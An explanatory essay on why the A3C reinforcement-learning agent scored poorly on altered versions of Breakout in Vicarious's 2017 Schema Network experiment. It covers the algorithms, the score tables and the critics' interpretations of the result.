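# Why Atari-playing agents failed on altered versions of Breakout

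## What are Breakout, A3C and a zero-shot test?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, a program that acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more frequent. Video games suit the method because they already keep score, and from 2013 such agents learned to play old Atari games from little more than the screen image and the score. In 2017 researchers at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, trained one of these agents, A3C, on Breakout and then tested it on slightly altered versions of the game, where it scored poorly. Critics cited the result as evidence that these agents learn patterns of pixels and have no concept of a paddle or a wall. A rival explanation is that the game varied too little during training.

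### The game and its test bed

Atari released Breakout in arcades in 1976 and on its home console, the Atari 2600, in 1978. The player slides a paddle left and right near the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, with some colours worth more than others. The player loses a life if the ball gets past the paddle, and the console version gives five lives. A good player opens a channel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks without returning to the paddle. The current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, lists four actions for a program that plays the game: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. Firing serves the ball at the start and after each lost life. The paddle always stays at the same height, and the bricks always start in the same rows.

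The Arcade Learning Environment turned games like this into a standard test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a software layer around an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 on a modern computer. At each step the layer gives the agent the screen (160 by 210 pixels, from a palette of 128 colours), receives a joystick action, and returns a reward, which is normally the change in the score. An episode runs from the reset to the end of the game. The emulator could run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed, so an agent could play far more than any person. Outside developers had made the games, so researchers could not design a test to favour their own method. Within five years hundreds of papers had used it.

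In early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the same joystick moves always produced the same game, because neither the console nor the emulator had a source of randomness. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an agent could therefore reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves, without using the screen at all. To fix this, they introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes ignore the new action and repeat the previous one. In the current Breakout, this happens with probability 0.25. They also made alternative game modes available, and the current Breakout has twelve.

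### Policy, reward, value and advantage

At each step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, here the last few screen images, and picks an action $a_t$. The game answers with a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training tries to make the return as large as possible, that is, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

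$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A3C's Atari runs used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. The agent held each chosen action for four frames, so it made fifteen choices a second. A point a hundred choices ahead, or a little under seven seconds away, therefore counted for about 0.37 of an immediate point.

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. If the ball is dropping towards the left edge while the paddle is in the middle, moving left has a positive advantage and moving right has a negative one. When the ball is high and rising, every action has an advantage near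 zero, because the agent has time to correct a wrong move.

### How A3C learns

A3C stands for Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. "Actor" is the field's name for the policy, and "critic" for an estimate of the value function that the method learns alongside it. Training repeats a short cycle. The agent plays up to five actions with its current policy, and the procedure adds up the rewards that came in and compares the total with the critic's prediction. If an action led to more than the critic predicted, the procedure makes that action more probable in that state, and if it led to less, less probable. In symbols, the weights of the policy move in the direction

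$$\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)\,\hat{A}_t$$

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k}; \theta_v) - V(s_t; \theta_v)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action the agent took. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives how much a small increase in each weight would change the quantity after it, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the direction in which changing the weights makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. (Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's probability, which offsets the agent's tendency to try common actions more often.) $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage, and it sets the size and sign of the change to the weights. Its first terms are the discounted rewards of the next $k$ steps, with $k$ at most five.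 $V(\cdot\,; \theta_v)$ is the critic's estimate of future discounted reward, with weights $\theta_v$. The term $V(s_{t+k}; \theta_v)$ estimates the rewards after those $k$ steps, and is zero if the game has ended. The last term, $V(s_t; \theta_v)$, is the critic's prediction from the current state, which is subtracted so that the advantage is positive when the outcome is better than predicted.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current state at 2.0, the ball breaks a one-point brick on the fourth of the next five actions, and the critic estimates the value of the state after the fifth at 1.9. Then $\hat{A}_t = 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 \times 1.9 - 2.0$, or about 0.78, and the first of the five actions becomes more probable. Without the brick, $\hat{A}_t$ is about −0.19, and the action becomes less probable. The update makes the action more probable even if it had nothing to do with breaking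 the brick, and such accidents average out only over a great many games. The formula also doesn't refer to a ball or a brick, so any change of weights will do if it makes the action more probable on that screen.

Subtracting the critic's prediction looks as if it might distort the learning, but on average it does not. In any state the probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

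and a quantity that depends on the state alone only ever multiplies zero. The textbook treatment in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) draws the consequence: the expected gradient stays the same, while a good baseline reduces the noise. Without one, every action in a favourable position would get a push upward simply because points were coming anyway.

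A3C trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between the total reward it predicts and the total observed. It also adds a small entropy bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which keeps the policy from settling on one too early.

A3C is called "asynchronous" because its parallel threads update shared weights without waiting for each other. Sixteen threads on one ordinary computer each play their own copy of the game. Each thread fetches the weights, plays a few actions, calculates an update to the weights and applies it. Successive frames of one game look almost alike, and learning from them in order tends to make a network unstable, so A3C learns from sixteen games at different stages to get more varied examples. But when A3C trains on Breakout, the copies differ only in how far the game has progressed. They all have the same paddle height and the same wall.

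A3C performed well for its time. After four days of training on sixteen processor cores, the plain version averaged 681.9 points on Breakout, and a version with a memory component averaged 766.8. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the DeepMind method that started this line of work in 2013, scored 303.9.

### The network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues designed the network for DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). According to the supplement of *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some of the Atari experiments with A3C used the same network. Its input is the last four screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen shows where the ball is, but more than one is needed to show where it is heading.

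Two convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, applying each one at every position, so a filter that responds to some shape responds to it anywhere on the screen. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4, and together they reduce the screen to a 9 by 9 grid with 32 numbers in each cell. A fully connected layer of 256 units then combines all 2,592 numbers, and each unit has separate weights for every cell of the grid. With four actions, the network has roughly 677,000 weights, about 664,000 of them in this layer. Most of the weights are therefore tied to particular places on the screen, which may help explain why a small shift can disrupt such a network. The 256 units feed two outputs, a probability for each action, which is the policy, and a single number, which is the critic's estimate of the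 value.

### Model-free and model-based learning

A3C is model-free, meaning that it learns which actions earn points and how many points to expect, but its training doesn't require it to predict the next screen. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) distinguishes such methods from model-based ones, which use experience mainly to learn how the environment behaves and then use that learned model to help find a policy. Researchers usually choose model-based methods to learn from less data.

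Bellemare and colleagues gave an early sign of how much a good model can help. They let two search methods plan ahead using the emulator as a perfect model, and between them these methods beat every learning agent and every simple baseline on 49 of 55 games. On Asterix, the better search method scored 290,700 and the best learner 987. The comparison is uneven, since the planners were given their model and took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Vicarious's Schema Network has to learn its model, as rules about how objects affect one another, and then plans with it.

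The distinction between a model and a policy matters when someone alters the game. If the paddle is slightly higher but the ball bounces as before, a correct model of the bouncing still holds, and planning can use it to work out new actions. A policy has no planning step, so its actions on the new screen depend entirely on how the network generalizes from the screens it was trained on.

### What a zero-shot test adds

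Agents of the period were mostly trained and scored on the same game. The 2013 DQN work used one network design for seven games, but trained it afresh on each and scored it on that same unmodified game. Bellemare and colleagues warned that training and evaluating on the same data can grossly overstate performance, so they used five Atari games to choose settings such as the learning rate and fifty others for the final evaluation. But the agent still trained for 5,000 episodes on each of those fifty games before the 500 episodes that counted toward its score. A3C's Breakout scores above come from a somewhat stricter protocol, "human starts", which begins each test game at a point that a human player had reached but keeps the paddle, walls and rules the same as in training.

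The A3C work itself included an exception. Mnih, Badia and colleagues also trained an agent in Labyrinth, a 3D environment that generated a new random maze for every episode, so the agent could not rely on a memorised route. It earned rewards for finding apples and portals. Its final average score was around 50, which they took as a sign that it had learned a reasonable general strategy for exploring mazes.

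In a zero-shot test, researchers freeze the weights of an agent trained on one version of a game and score it on a version it has not played. The score therefore reflects only what the agent learned from the original game. Other transfer tests let the agent keep learning in the new version and measure how quickly it improves. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes the variants of Breakout built for the Vicarious experiment, in which objects sit in different places but their movements and the sources of reward stay the same. In the simplest variant, the paddle is a few pixels higher. Such a test can distinguish agents that perform equally well in training. A policy that depends on exact screen positions and a policy that follows the ball relative to the paddle may earn the same points in standard Breakout, but they score differently when the paddle is placed higher.

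A low score on such a test still leaves the cause open, and there are two main explanations of A3C's.

The pixel-pattern explanation is that the agent learned responses to particular screen images rather than to objects and their relations. When the image changes, those responses no longer work, even though a person would recognise the same paddle, ball and wall.

The training-variation explanation is that the agent failed because the altered feature never varied during training, so the agent never learned from its rewards how to respond to a change. On this explanation, the same kind of agent could have learned to cope if the paddle's height or the layout of the walls had varied from game to game.

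## What did the Vicarious experiment do, and how did A3C score?

The scores that both explanations have to fit come from a version of Breakout that Vicarious wrote itself. Having its own version made small changes to the game easy, according to Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post on the company's website. In this version, the player loses points when a ball gets past the paddle, whereas in the Atari game the player loses a life and the score doesn't change. This affects every score below, and it means scores can be negative. A score near zero means only that an agent's gains from bricks and losses from missed balls roughly cancelled out, so the agent may still have hit bricks.

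### The variants

The variants differ a good deal in how much new behaviour they ask of a player.

In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher, so the ball comes back from the bricks slightly sooner. A good player barely has to adjust, because keeping the paddle under the ball still works.

In Middle Wall, a wall stands in the middle of the screen. A player who only keeps the paddle under the ball will not lose points, but a ball that hits the wall bounces back before reaching the bricks. To score, the player has to aim around the wall by choosing which part of the paddle hits the ball.

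Random Target has a single group of bricks. When the ball hits any brick, the whole group disappears and reappears at a random new position, so the player has to aim again after every hit.

Juggling has three balls and no bricks, so the player can't gain points and the best possible score is zero. The balls start so that a perfect player could keep all three in the air. The player has to identify the lowest ball that is moving down and deal with it first.

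In Half Negative Bricks, the player loses a point when the ball destroys a brick of certain colours. These bricks are all on one half of the wall, so the player should aim for the other half. This variant has its own training game, described below with its results.

So a player who has only learned to stay under the ball should do well on Offset Paddle, might manage part of Juggling, and should score little on the variants that need aim. MichiganCOG's *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, a public copy of the code Vicarious released, includes an interactive mode for playing the variants by hand.

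### Entities and schemas

The Schema Network, which Kansky and colleagues compared with A3C, takes a list of entities as input instead of raw pixels, so it needs a separate vision system to find the objects. In this experiment, each pixel of each object was an entity, with 53 yes-or-no attributes for what it was part of: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Exactly one of the 53 was on for each entity, and further attributes recorded its position. The network had to learn which part labels matter, for example that it makes no difference which part of a brick the ball hits.

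A schema is a small rule that predicts one attribute of one entity, or a reward, at the next time step. It has a list of preconditions and fires only if all of them hold, which makes it a logical AND. The preconditions are attributes of entities, and they can also include an action by the player. One example in Vicarious' post is the paddle moving left when the player chooses "left" and the space to its left is empty. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and then it is enough for one of them to fire, which is a logical OR. The ball may turn up at a given spot because it bounced off the paddle, a brick or a side wall, or because it was already flying that way, and each of these causes has its own schema. In symbols:

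$$\phi = \text{AND}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_H, a)$$

$$\alpha^{(t+1)} = \text{OR}(\phi^{1}, \dots, \phi^{Q}, \Lambda)$$

Here $\phi$ is a schema, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_H$ are its preconditions at time $t$, each 1 or 0, and $a$ is the optional action. In the second line, $\phi^1$ to $\phi^Q$ are all the schemas that predict the attribute $\alpha$. Kansky and colleagues call the last term, $\Lambda$, a self-transition. It is 1 if the attribute is on now and no schema predicts a change, so a brick that nothing hits stays where it is.

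The system learns each schema as a template and copies it to every position, time step and combination of entities that could fit. A rule about a ball just above a piece of paddle doesn't include screen height, so it applies equally well when the paddle sits a few pixels higher.

### Working through one schema

A ball bouncing off a paddle illustrates such a rule. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, modified the method so that every pixel of the screen is an entity and a schema can refer to the last two frames. Their form is easier to follow because two frames let a rule account for the ball's direction.

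Suppose, to keep it simple, that the ball moves diagonally by one pixel per frame. It is falling to the right and has just reached the pixel directly above the paddle. On the next frame it should be one pixel up and one to the right. A schema that predicts the ball at that new pixel needs three preconditions:

- the ball is now one pixel down and one to the left of the new pixel;
- a piece of paddle is now directly under the ball;
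- one frame ago the ball was two pixels to the left of the new pixel.

Each precondition prevents a mistake. Without the second, the rule would also fire for a ball in empty space, which keeps falling. Without the third, it would also fire for a ball falling to the left, which bounces up and to the left. If the bounce angle also depends on which part of the paddle the ball hits, the system needs a separate schema for each part, with that part's label in the second precondition.

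In Gorodetskiy and colleagues' version, a companion schema removes the ball from its old pixel. In the original, the self-transition does this by no longer carrying over the old position once some schema predicts a move.

### How the system learns its schemas

The Schema Network gathers its own data by planning with the schemas it has so far and occasionally taking a random action to explore. For each entity at each step, it records a binary row $x_n$ containing the attributes of that entity and its neighbours, and a label $y_n$, which is 1 if the attribute being predicted was on at the next step. A candidate schema is a binary column $w$ that marks which entries of $x_n$ must be 1. The product $(1 - x_n)\,w$ counts the required conditions that are missing in example $n$, and the schema fires if that count is zero.

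The ideal would be the set of schemas that makes the fewest wrong predictions with the fewest conditions. Finding it is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless for anything but very small games, so Kansky and colleagues add one schema at a time. The procedure picks an example in which the attribute came on and no existing schema predicted it, puts it in a set called "solved", and looks for a rule that covers it:

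$$\min_{w \in [0,1]^{D}} \sum_{n:\, y_n = 1} (1-x_n)\,w$$

$$\text{subject to } (1-x_n)\,w \ge 1 \text{ for all } n \text{ with } y_n = 0, \qquad (1-x_n)\,w = 0 \text{ for all } n \in \text{solved}$$

$D$ is the number of entries in a row. The first constraint stops the rule from firing on any example in which the attribute stayed off, by requiring each of those examples to lack at least one of the rule's conditions. The second makes the rule fire on the chosen example. Among the rules that satisfy both, the minimisation favours one that comes close to firing on as many other positive examples as possible. Letting the entries of $w$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the search into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly, and the solution usually consists of ones and zeros anyway.

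In the bounce example, suppose there are three observations: a ball falling to the right onto the paddle, a ball falling to the left onto it, and a ball falling to the right through empty space. Only the first ball ended up at the new pixel. A rule that requires only the ball's present position fires on all three, giving two false alarms and breaking the first constraint. The rule with all three preconditions passes because they all hold in the first case and exactly one fails in each of the others.

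A second linear programme then removes every condition the rule doesn't need. If every bounce so far happened under a red brick, the first step might have included the brick as a condition, and the second would remove it. The procedure repeats until it reaches a set number of schemas. It fails if the same input appears with two different outcomes, because no rule can then avoid false alarms, so Kansky and colleagues removed such contradictions from the data beforehand. Their version of Breakout is deterministic, so it produces no real contradictions.

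### Planning backward from a reward

To choose actions, the system copies its schemas across a window of future time steps, building a graph that links the present screen and the possible actions to possible rewards. A forward pass through the graph marks every reward that might occur within the window, but it also marks some that cannot. If an object could move to either A or B, the pass treats both positions as reachable, so it wrongly accepts a reward that requires the object to be in both places at once.

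The system then takes the earliest positive reward that the pass marked, assumes that it happens, and works back through its causes. Suppose the reward is a point for a brick. The ball must be next to the brick one step earlier, a little lower the step before that, and so on back to the paddle, where the bounce schema requires a piece of paddle under the ball. If the paddle is now six pixels too far to the right, the schemas for paddle movement require six moves to the left before the ball arrives, and those six actions are the plan. If a step would need two different actions at once, the search backs up and tries another cause of the same event, which it can do because the OR keeps the causes separate. If no route works, the system tries the next reward.

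Once the planner has found a reachable reward, it goes through the penalties in the same way and rules out as many missed balls as it can without giving up that reward. If it finds no reachable reward, it tries to avoid the earliest penalty. The agent then carries out the actions and plans again.

Gorodetskiy and colleagues had two problems with this kind of planning. Some of their learned schemas included an action that had merely coincided with the event in training, so the planner needed extra mechanisms to handle the resulting false conflicts. Their agent also sometimes left bricks standing, because once it had cleared part of the wall up to the top, the next reward lay beyond its planning window. But when they added a second ball without further training, the average score stayed about the same, which gives some independent support to the claim that learned rules carry over.

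### Training and inputs

Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of Standard Breakout, a little under an hour of play at the Atari's speed. They trained the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout, a reduced version of the game, which can be enough for learning rules that refer only to an entity and its neighbours. On the variants, each episode ended after at most 2,500 frames. They made five training attempts with each method. Their choice of which attempts to average favours A3C, because they used all five for the Schema Network but only the best two for A3C, which had converged less reliably when they trained both methods on Mini Breakout.

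The Schema Network received labelled entities, so a fair comparison required giving A3C something similar. Kansky and colleagues tested two versions of A3C. One received only the colour image, which has three channels, for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The other received the image plus 34 more channels. Four of these marked the kind of object a pixel belonged to, such as brick, ball or wall, and thirty marked the individual parts of the paddle, one pixel each. The researchers left out the parts of the other objects to save training time, and argued that this could only help A3C because those parts don't affect how things move or what scores.

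### Scores on the four layout variants

The table gives the average score per episode, with the spread after the ± sign.

| | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
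| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network had the highest score on every variant, and it scored almost as well on Juggling as on the standard game. It did better on Offset Paddle than on the standard game, possibly because the ball travels a shorter distance between paddle and bricks, which allows more hits before the frame limit. Its weakest result relative to the standard game was on Random Target, though the bricks are arranged differently there, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

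A3C's most striking failure is on Offset Paddle, the variant that requires the least new behaviour. From images alone it averaged 0.60, so it lost about as many points from missed balls as it won from bricks. Its scores varied widely, with a spread of 20.05, and some were well above zero while others were well below. The table has no A3C score for Standard Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown.

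Kansky and colleagues point out that the Schema Network's average beats the better A3C average by more than one standard deviation on every variant. This is correct, but only barely on Juggling, where the gap is 17.41 points and the standard deviation of that A3C score is 17.39.

The 34 extra channels raised A3C's score by 10.5 points on Offset Paddle and by almost 22 on Juggling, two variations where the player mainly has to get the paddle under a ball. They made practically no difference on Middle Wall and Random Target, where the player has to aim. This is only weak evidence that the labels taught A3C to find the paddle but not to aim, because the scores had spreads of up to 20 points and each average came from only two training runs. A3C scored far below the Schema Network with either set of inputs.

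### Half Negative Bricks

An agent can score highly in standard Breakout without knowing why it receives a point, since every brick is worth hitting. Kansky and colleagues designed a separate test for this knowledge. In the training game, Random Negative Bricks, six brick colours gave a point and two took one away, and the negative bricks appeared in random positions 33% of the time. In the test game, all the positive bricks were on one half of the wall and all the negative ones were on the other.

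An agent that ignores colour does reasonably well in training, because about two in three bricks are positive and the average brick is worth roughly a third of a point. In the test, the same agent should gain nothing, because it hits positive and negative bricks about equally often. An agent that has connected colour with reward can aim for the positive ones. Test episodes ended after 1,000 frames.

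The published scores match that prediction, but those in the draft that Kansky and colleagues submitted for anonymous review don't. The draft's table has the same scores as the published one for the four layout variants but quite different ones here.

| Half Negative Bricks | Published paper | Review draft |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 5.95 ± 5.53 |
| A3C, image and entities | 1.55 ± 6.41 | −1.75 ± 6.93 |
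| Schema Network | 5.77 ± 4.30 | 6.34 ± 4.53 |

In the draft, A3C with images alone scored within half a point of the Schema Network, and the extra channels lowered its score. In the published paper, the version with extra channels scored higher than the image-only version. The image-only score changed by almost ten points, although the draft and the published paper both state that A3C was trained on 200,000 frames of Random Negative Bricks. The Schema Network's training did change, from 100,000 frames of a mini version to the same 200,000 frames as A3C. The draft and the published paper also both say that A3C shows no preference for either half and averages near zero, which doesn't fit the draft's score of 5.95.

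The Schema Network's score is stable at around 6, so the test is decent evidence that it learned which colours earn points, but poor evidence about A3C. Even in the published table, the Schema Network leads the better A3C version by 4.22 points, which is less than the spread of either agent's scores.

### The comparison with Progressive Networks

A zero-shot test gives an agent no chance to adjust. Kansky and colleagues also ran one comparison in which both sides could keep training, and there they used an opponent designed for transfer. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, had proposed a way to add new tasks to a trained network without damaging what it already does. They train a first network, which they call a column, on the first task and then freeze its weights. For the second task they add a new column with random weights, and each of its layers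 receives input both from its own previous layer and, through "lateral" connections, from the corresponding layer of the frozen column:

$$h_i^{(2)} = f\!\left(W_i^{(2)} h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i\, h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right)$$

$h_i^{(2)}$ is the output of layer $i$ in the new column, $W_i^{(2)}$ is that layer's weights, and $U_i$ is the weights of the lateral connections from the old column. The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts $W_i^{(2)}$ and $U_i$ but doesn't change the old column, so the new column can use the old features or ignore them.

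Each column was an A3C agent. Rusu and colleagues tested the method on versions of Pong with the screen flipped, zoomed, recoloured or noisy. They measured each network's average score during training as a percentage of the average for an agent trained from scratch on the altered game. The two-column network averaged 209%, compared with 181% for retraining every weight of the old network and 35% for retraining only its output layer. When they flipped Pong horizontally, the new column reused the old one's convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer, because the paddle and ball were now in different places. One would expect this of a layer whose weights are tied to fixed places on the screen.

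Kansky and colleagues trained a Progressive Network and a Schema Network on 100,000 frames of Standard Breakout (called Large Breakout in one passage) and then on 45,000 frames of Middle Wall. The Progressive Network needed much of the additional training to learn the new layout. The Schema Network's performance did not depend on the extra frames, because it had already learned every rule it needed. This comparison, too, depends on the rules staying the same. The review draft mentions another variant, with moving obstacles, that the published paper leaves out. The Schema Network also needed additional training on that variant, because the obstacles introduced new dynamics.

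### How Kansky and colleagues interpreted the scores

Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had "failed to recognize the common dynamics" of the variants. They argued that a small shift of the paddle confused it because it had never learned that actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. They attributed this weakness to the same property that makes model-free methods attractive. These methods assume nothing about the structure of a game, so they can learn any game but have no objects or causes to carry over to the next one. The Schema Network does represent objects and causes, and they saw its high scores as a by-product of an accurate model.

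The researchers attributed part of the success to the input. Their results suggested that using entities as input can improve both training and generalization in agents like A3C, although Vicarious called the gain in generalization minor in its post. The researchers also noted that their test was simpler than the real world because every state, action and reward was a binary variable, the dynamics were deterministic, and the system had no uncertainty about what the entities were.

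The Vicarious researchers found A3C's scores unsurprising because the policy it had learned for the standard game was "no longer applicable" in the new ones. That explanation is fair for Middle Wall and Random Target, since A3C had never had to aim around a wall or at a moving target. It doesn't fit Offset Paddle, where keeping the paddle under the ball would still have worked. A3C's score of 0.60 there suggests that it had learned something narrower, which worked only with the paddle at its usual height.

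## What did critics conclude from the result, and does the experiment support them?

In an August 2017 post, Vicarious argued that an agent that understood cause and effect in Breakout would have no trouble with a higher paddle or an extra wall. Because A3C did have trouble, Vicarious concluded that it lacked this understanding and that the apparent intelligence of such agents amounted to "stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues". Vicarious compared A3C with a person, who recognises a ball, a paddle and bouncing within seconds, perhaps before looking at the score. It assumed that people would cope with the variants and published no human scores on them. Human scores were hardly necessary for Offset Paddle, but people might well drop a few balls in Juggling.

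The post treats two explanations for the failure as one. It says that A3C maps patterns of pixels to actions, and that it overfits to the statistics of the one version of the game it trained on. More varied training would fix the overfitting, but if the real problem is that A3C relies on pixel patterns, such training might only give it more patterns to learn.

### Marcus and overattribution

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) drew on the result in *Deep Learning*, which lists ten concerns about the method. The second is that networks are "deep" only in having many layers, while what they learn is shallow and transfers badly. Marcus criticised a widely circulated video of DQN, DeepMind's earlier agent, that described it as realising that it should dig a tunnel through the bricks. He called such descriptions overattributions, a term from comparative psychology for crediting an animal with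 a richer idea than its behaviour requires. He argued that, given the Vicarious variants, it is misleading to credit these agents with a concept like "wall" or "paddle". In his view, the agent had only approximated breaking through walls in a narrow set of heavily trained circumstances.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on the details of the experiment. An agent with a shallow policy and an agent with a real concept of a wall could earn the same score in standard Breakout, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent has the concept. Anyone who claims that the agent "realises" something needs other evidence. But Marcus also makes the stronger claim that the system has not learned the concept, and to support that, the scores on the altered versions would have to show that the agent lacks it. He also switches between agents, since the one in the video was DQN playing Atari's Breakout and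 the one that failed was A3C playing Vicarious's own version.

Gary Marcus had other evidence. His company, Geometric Intelligence, had seen similar failures in a slalom game, though he gives no figures. Researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI had constructed adversarial examples, images altered to mislead a network, that worked against both DQN and A3C. In language, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. The adversarial images are the least comparable to the Breakout result, because researchers searched for the most damaging change, whereas nobody chose the paddle's new height that way.

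Marcus's general theory is that such systems fail because neural networks interpolate well between examples they have seen but extrapolate badly beyond them. For Breakout, this is close to the training-variation explanation, since A3C had seen only one paddle height and so had nothing to interpolate between. If he is right, an agent trained at many heights should cope with the heights in between, although he would presumably still deny that it had a concept of a paddle.

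In a footnote, Marcus observed that the Schema Network handled several variations of Breakout but apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's system, which played many games with one set of training settings. Vicarious had by then shown Schema Networks also playing Space Invaders and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But Space Invaders required new kinds of schema for objects that appear and vanish, a filter for unpredictable events and a different planning method. Marcus's doubt was reasonable, since DeepMind's system needed no such adjustments from game to game.

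### Replies to Marcus

The sharpest and least specific reply came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Some Reddit users objected that Marcus had ignored recent advances, including methods that learn a new task from few or no examples. Neither reply addresses the raised paddle. In a later essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Marcus answered that he had never proposed abandoning deep learning, and noted that LeCun had himself criticised deep reinforcement learning.

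Others agreed with him and went further. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) called the failure of neural networks at extrapolation "absolute", a much stronger claim than any set of game scores could establish. Newer evidence also supports the criticism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) describes agents that fail to catch the ball in Pong when the opposing paddle is easier to beat.

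### What a score can and cannot show

These critics claim that the agent scores badly on the variants, has no concept of a paddle, has no causal model of the game, and merely reacts to pixels. A table of scores supports these four claims to very different degrees.

The experiment directly supports the claim about bad scores if "badly" means worse than the Schema Network. If it means worse than A3C's own play on the unchanged game, the table would also need A3C's score on that game.

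Whether the scores bear on concepts depends on what a concept is. If having a concept of a paddle just means playing well wherever the paddle is, then saying that an agent lacks the concept only restates its low score on Offset Paddle. If it means that something inside the network tracks the paddle and would follow it to a new height, the score is only indirect evidence, because a network could track the paddle and still lose if its later layers combined that signal wrongly with the ball's position. The version of A3C that received entity channels had the paddle labelled in its input at every height, yet it averaged 11.10 on Offset Paddle against the Schema Network's 41.42. Failure to recognise the paddle therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless training had taught the network to ignore the labels.

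A3C is model-free by design, so no experiment is needed to show that it lacks a causal model, at least if a model means something trained to predict the game. The scores can't show whether its network picked up some knowledge of the ball's motion anyway, because an agent can score well without a model, and an agent with a model can still miss points. The rule "keep the paddle under the ball" involves no prediction and works at any paddle height. The agent that Gorodetskiy and colleagues built had learned the rules of its game but still left bricks standing when the next reward lay beyond its planning window.

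Any fixed policy that takes the screen as input maps pixels to actions, so the criticism that A3C reacts to pixels would apply even if it had the top score on every variant. The serious part of the criticism is that the cues it relies on are brittle. To test that, a researcher has to change one thing on the screen at a time and record which actions the agent chooses. Episode scores can't separate the different errors, because a paddle that arrives late, one that goes to the wrong side and one that stops moving could all lose the same number of points.

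The claim about causal models also matters in arguments about AI risk. In her 2023 essay *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, Sarah Constantin explained why she did not expect AI to destroy humanity. One of her reasons was that agency requires causal reasoning about the consequences of one's actions. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asked why AIs wouldn't learn causal models from video games, where they can act and observe the results. The reader was asking about AI in general, but the Breakout experiment suggests a limit to the idea. A3C could move the paddle sideways but could never raise it or build a wall, so it could not learn the effects of either from its own actions. Constantin later withdrew much of her argument in *Rethinking AI*, though she still doubted that current models have agency.

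### The missing baselines in Breakout

The largest gap in the experiment is A3C's missing score on Standard Breakout, which Kansky and colleagues list as "N/A". A3C trained on that game, so its score there would not be zero-shot, whereas the Schema Network trained on Mini Breakout and had not seen the standard game before. This reasoning is consistent, but without that score, readers can't tell how much worse A3C did when the paddle moved. Vicarious wrote that the same agent had reached "expert scores" on the original, but gave no figure. The published numbers alone therefore don't rule out a more mundane explanation than the two main ones, which is that the A3C agent was never very good.

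The table also has no score for random play. A missed ball costs points in this version of the game, so random play probably scores below zero, and 0.60 may be well above that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A3C scored 30 on the standard game and random play scored −30 on both versions. A score of 0.60 would then mean that A3C had kept about half of its advantage over random play. If random play instead scored −2 on both versions, A3C would have kept about 8%. The published table is therefore consistent with both an impaired agent and a nearly helpless one.

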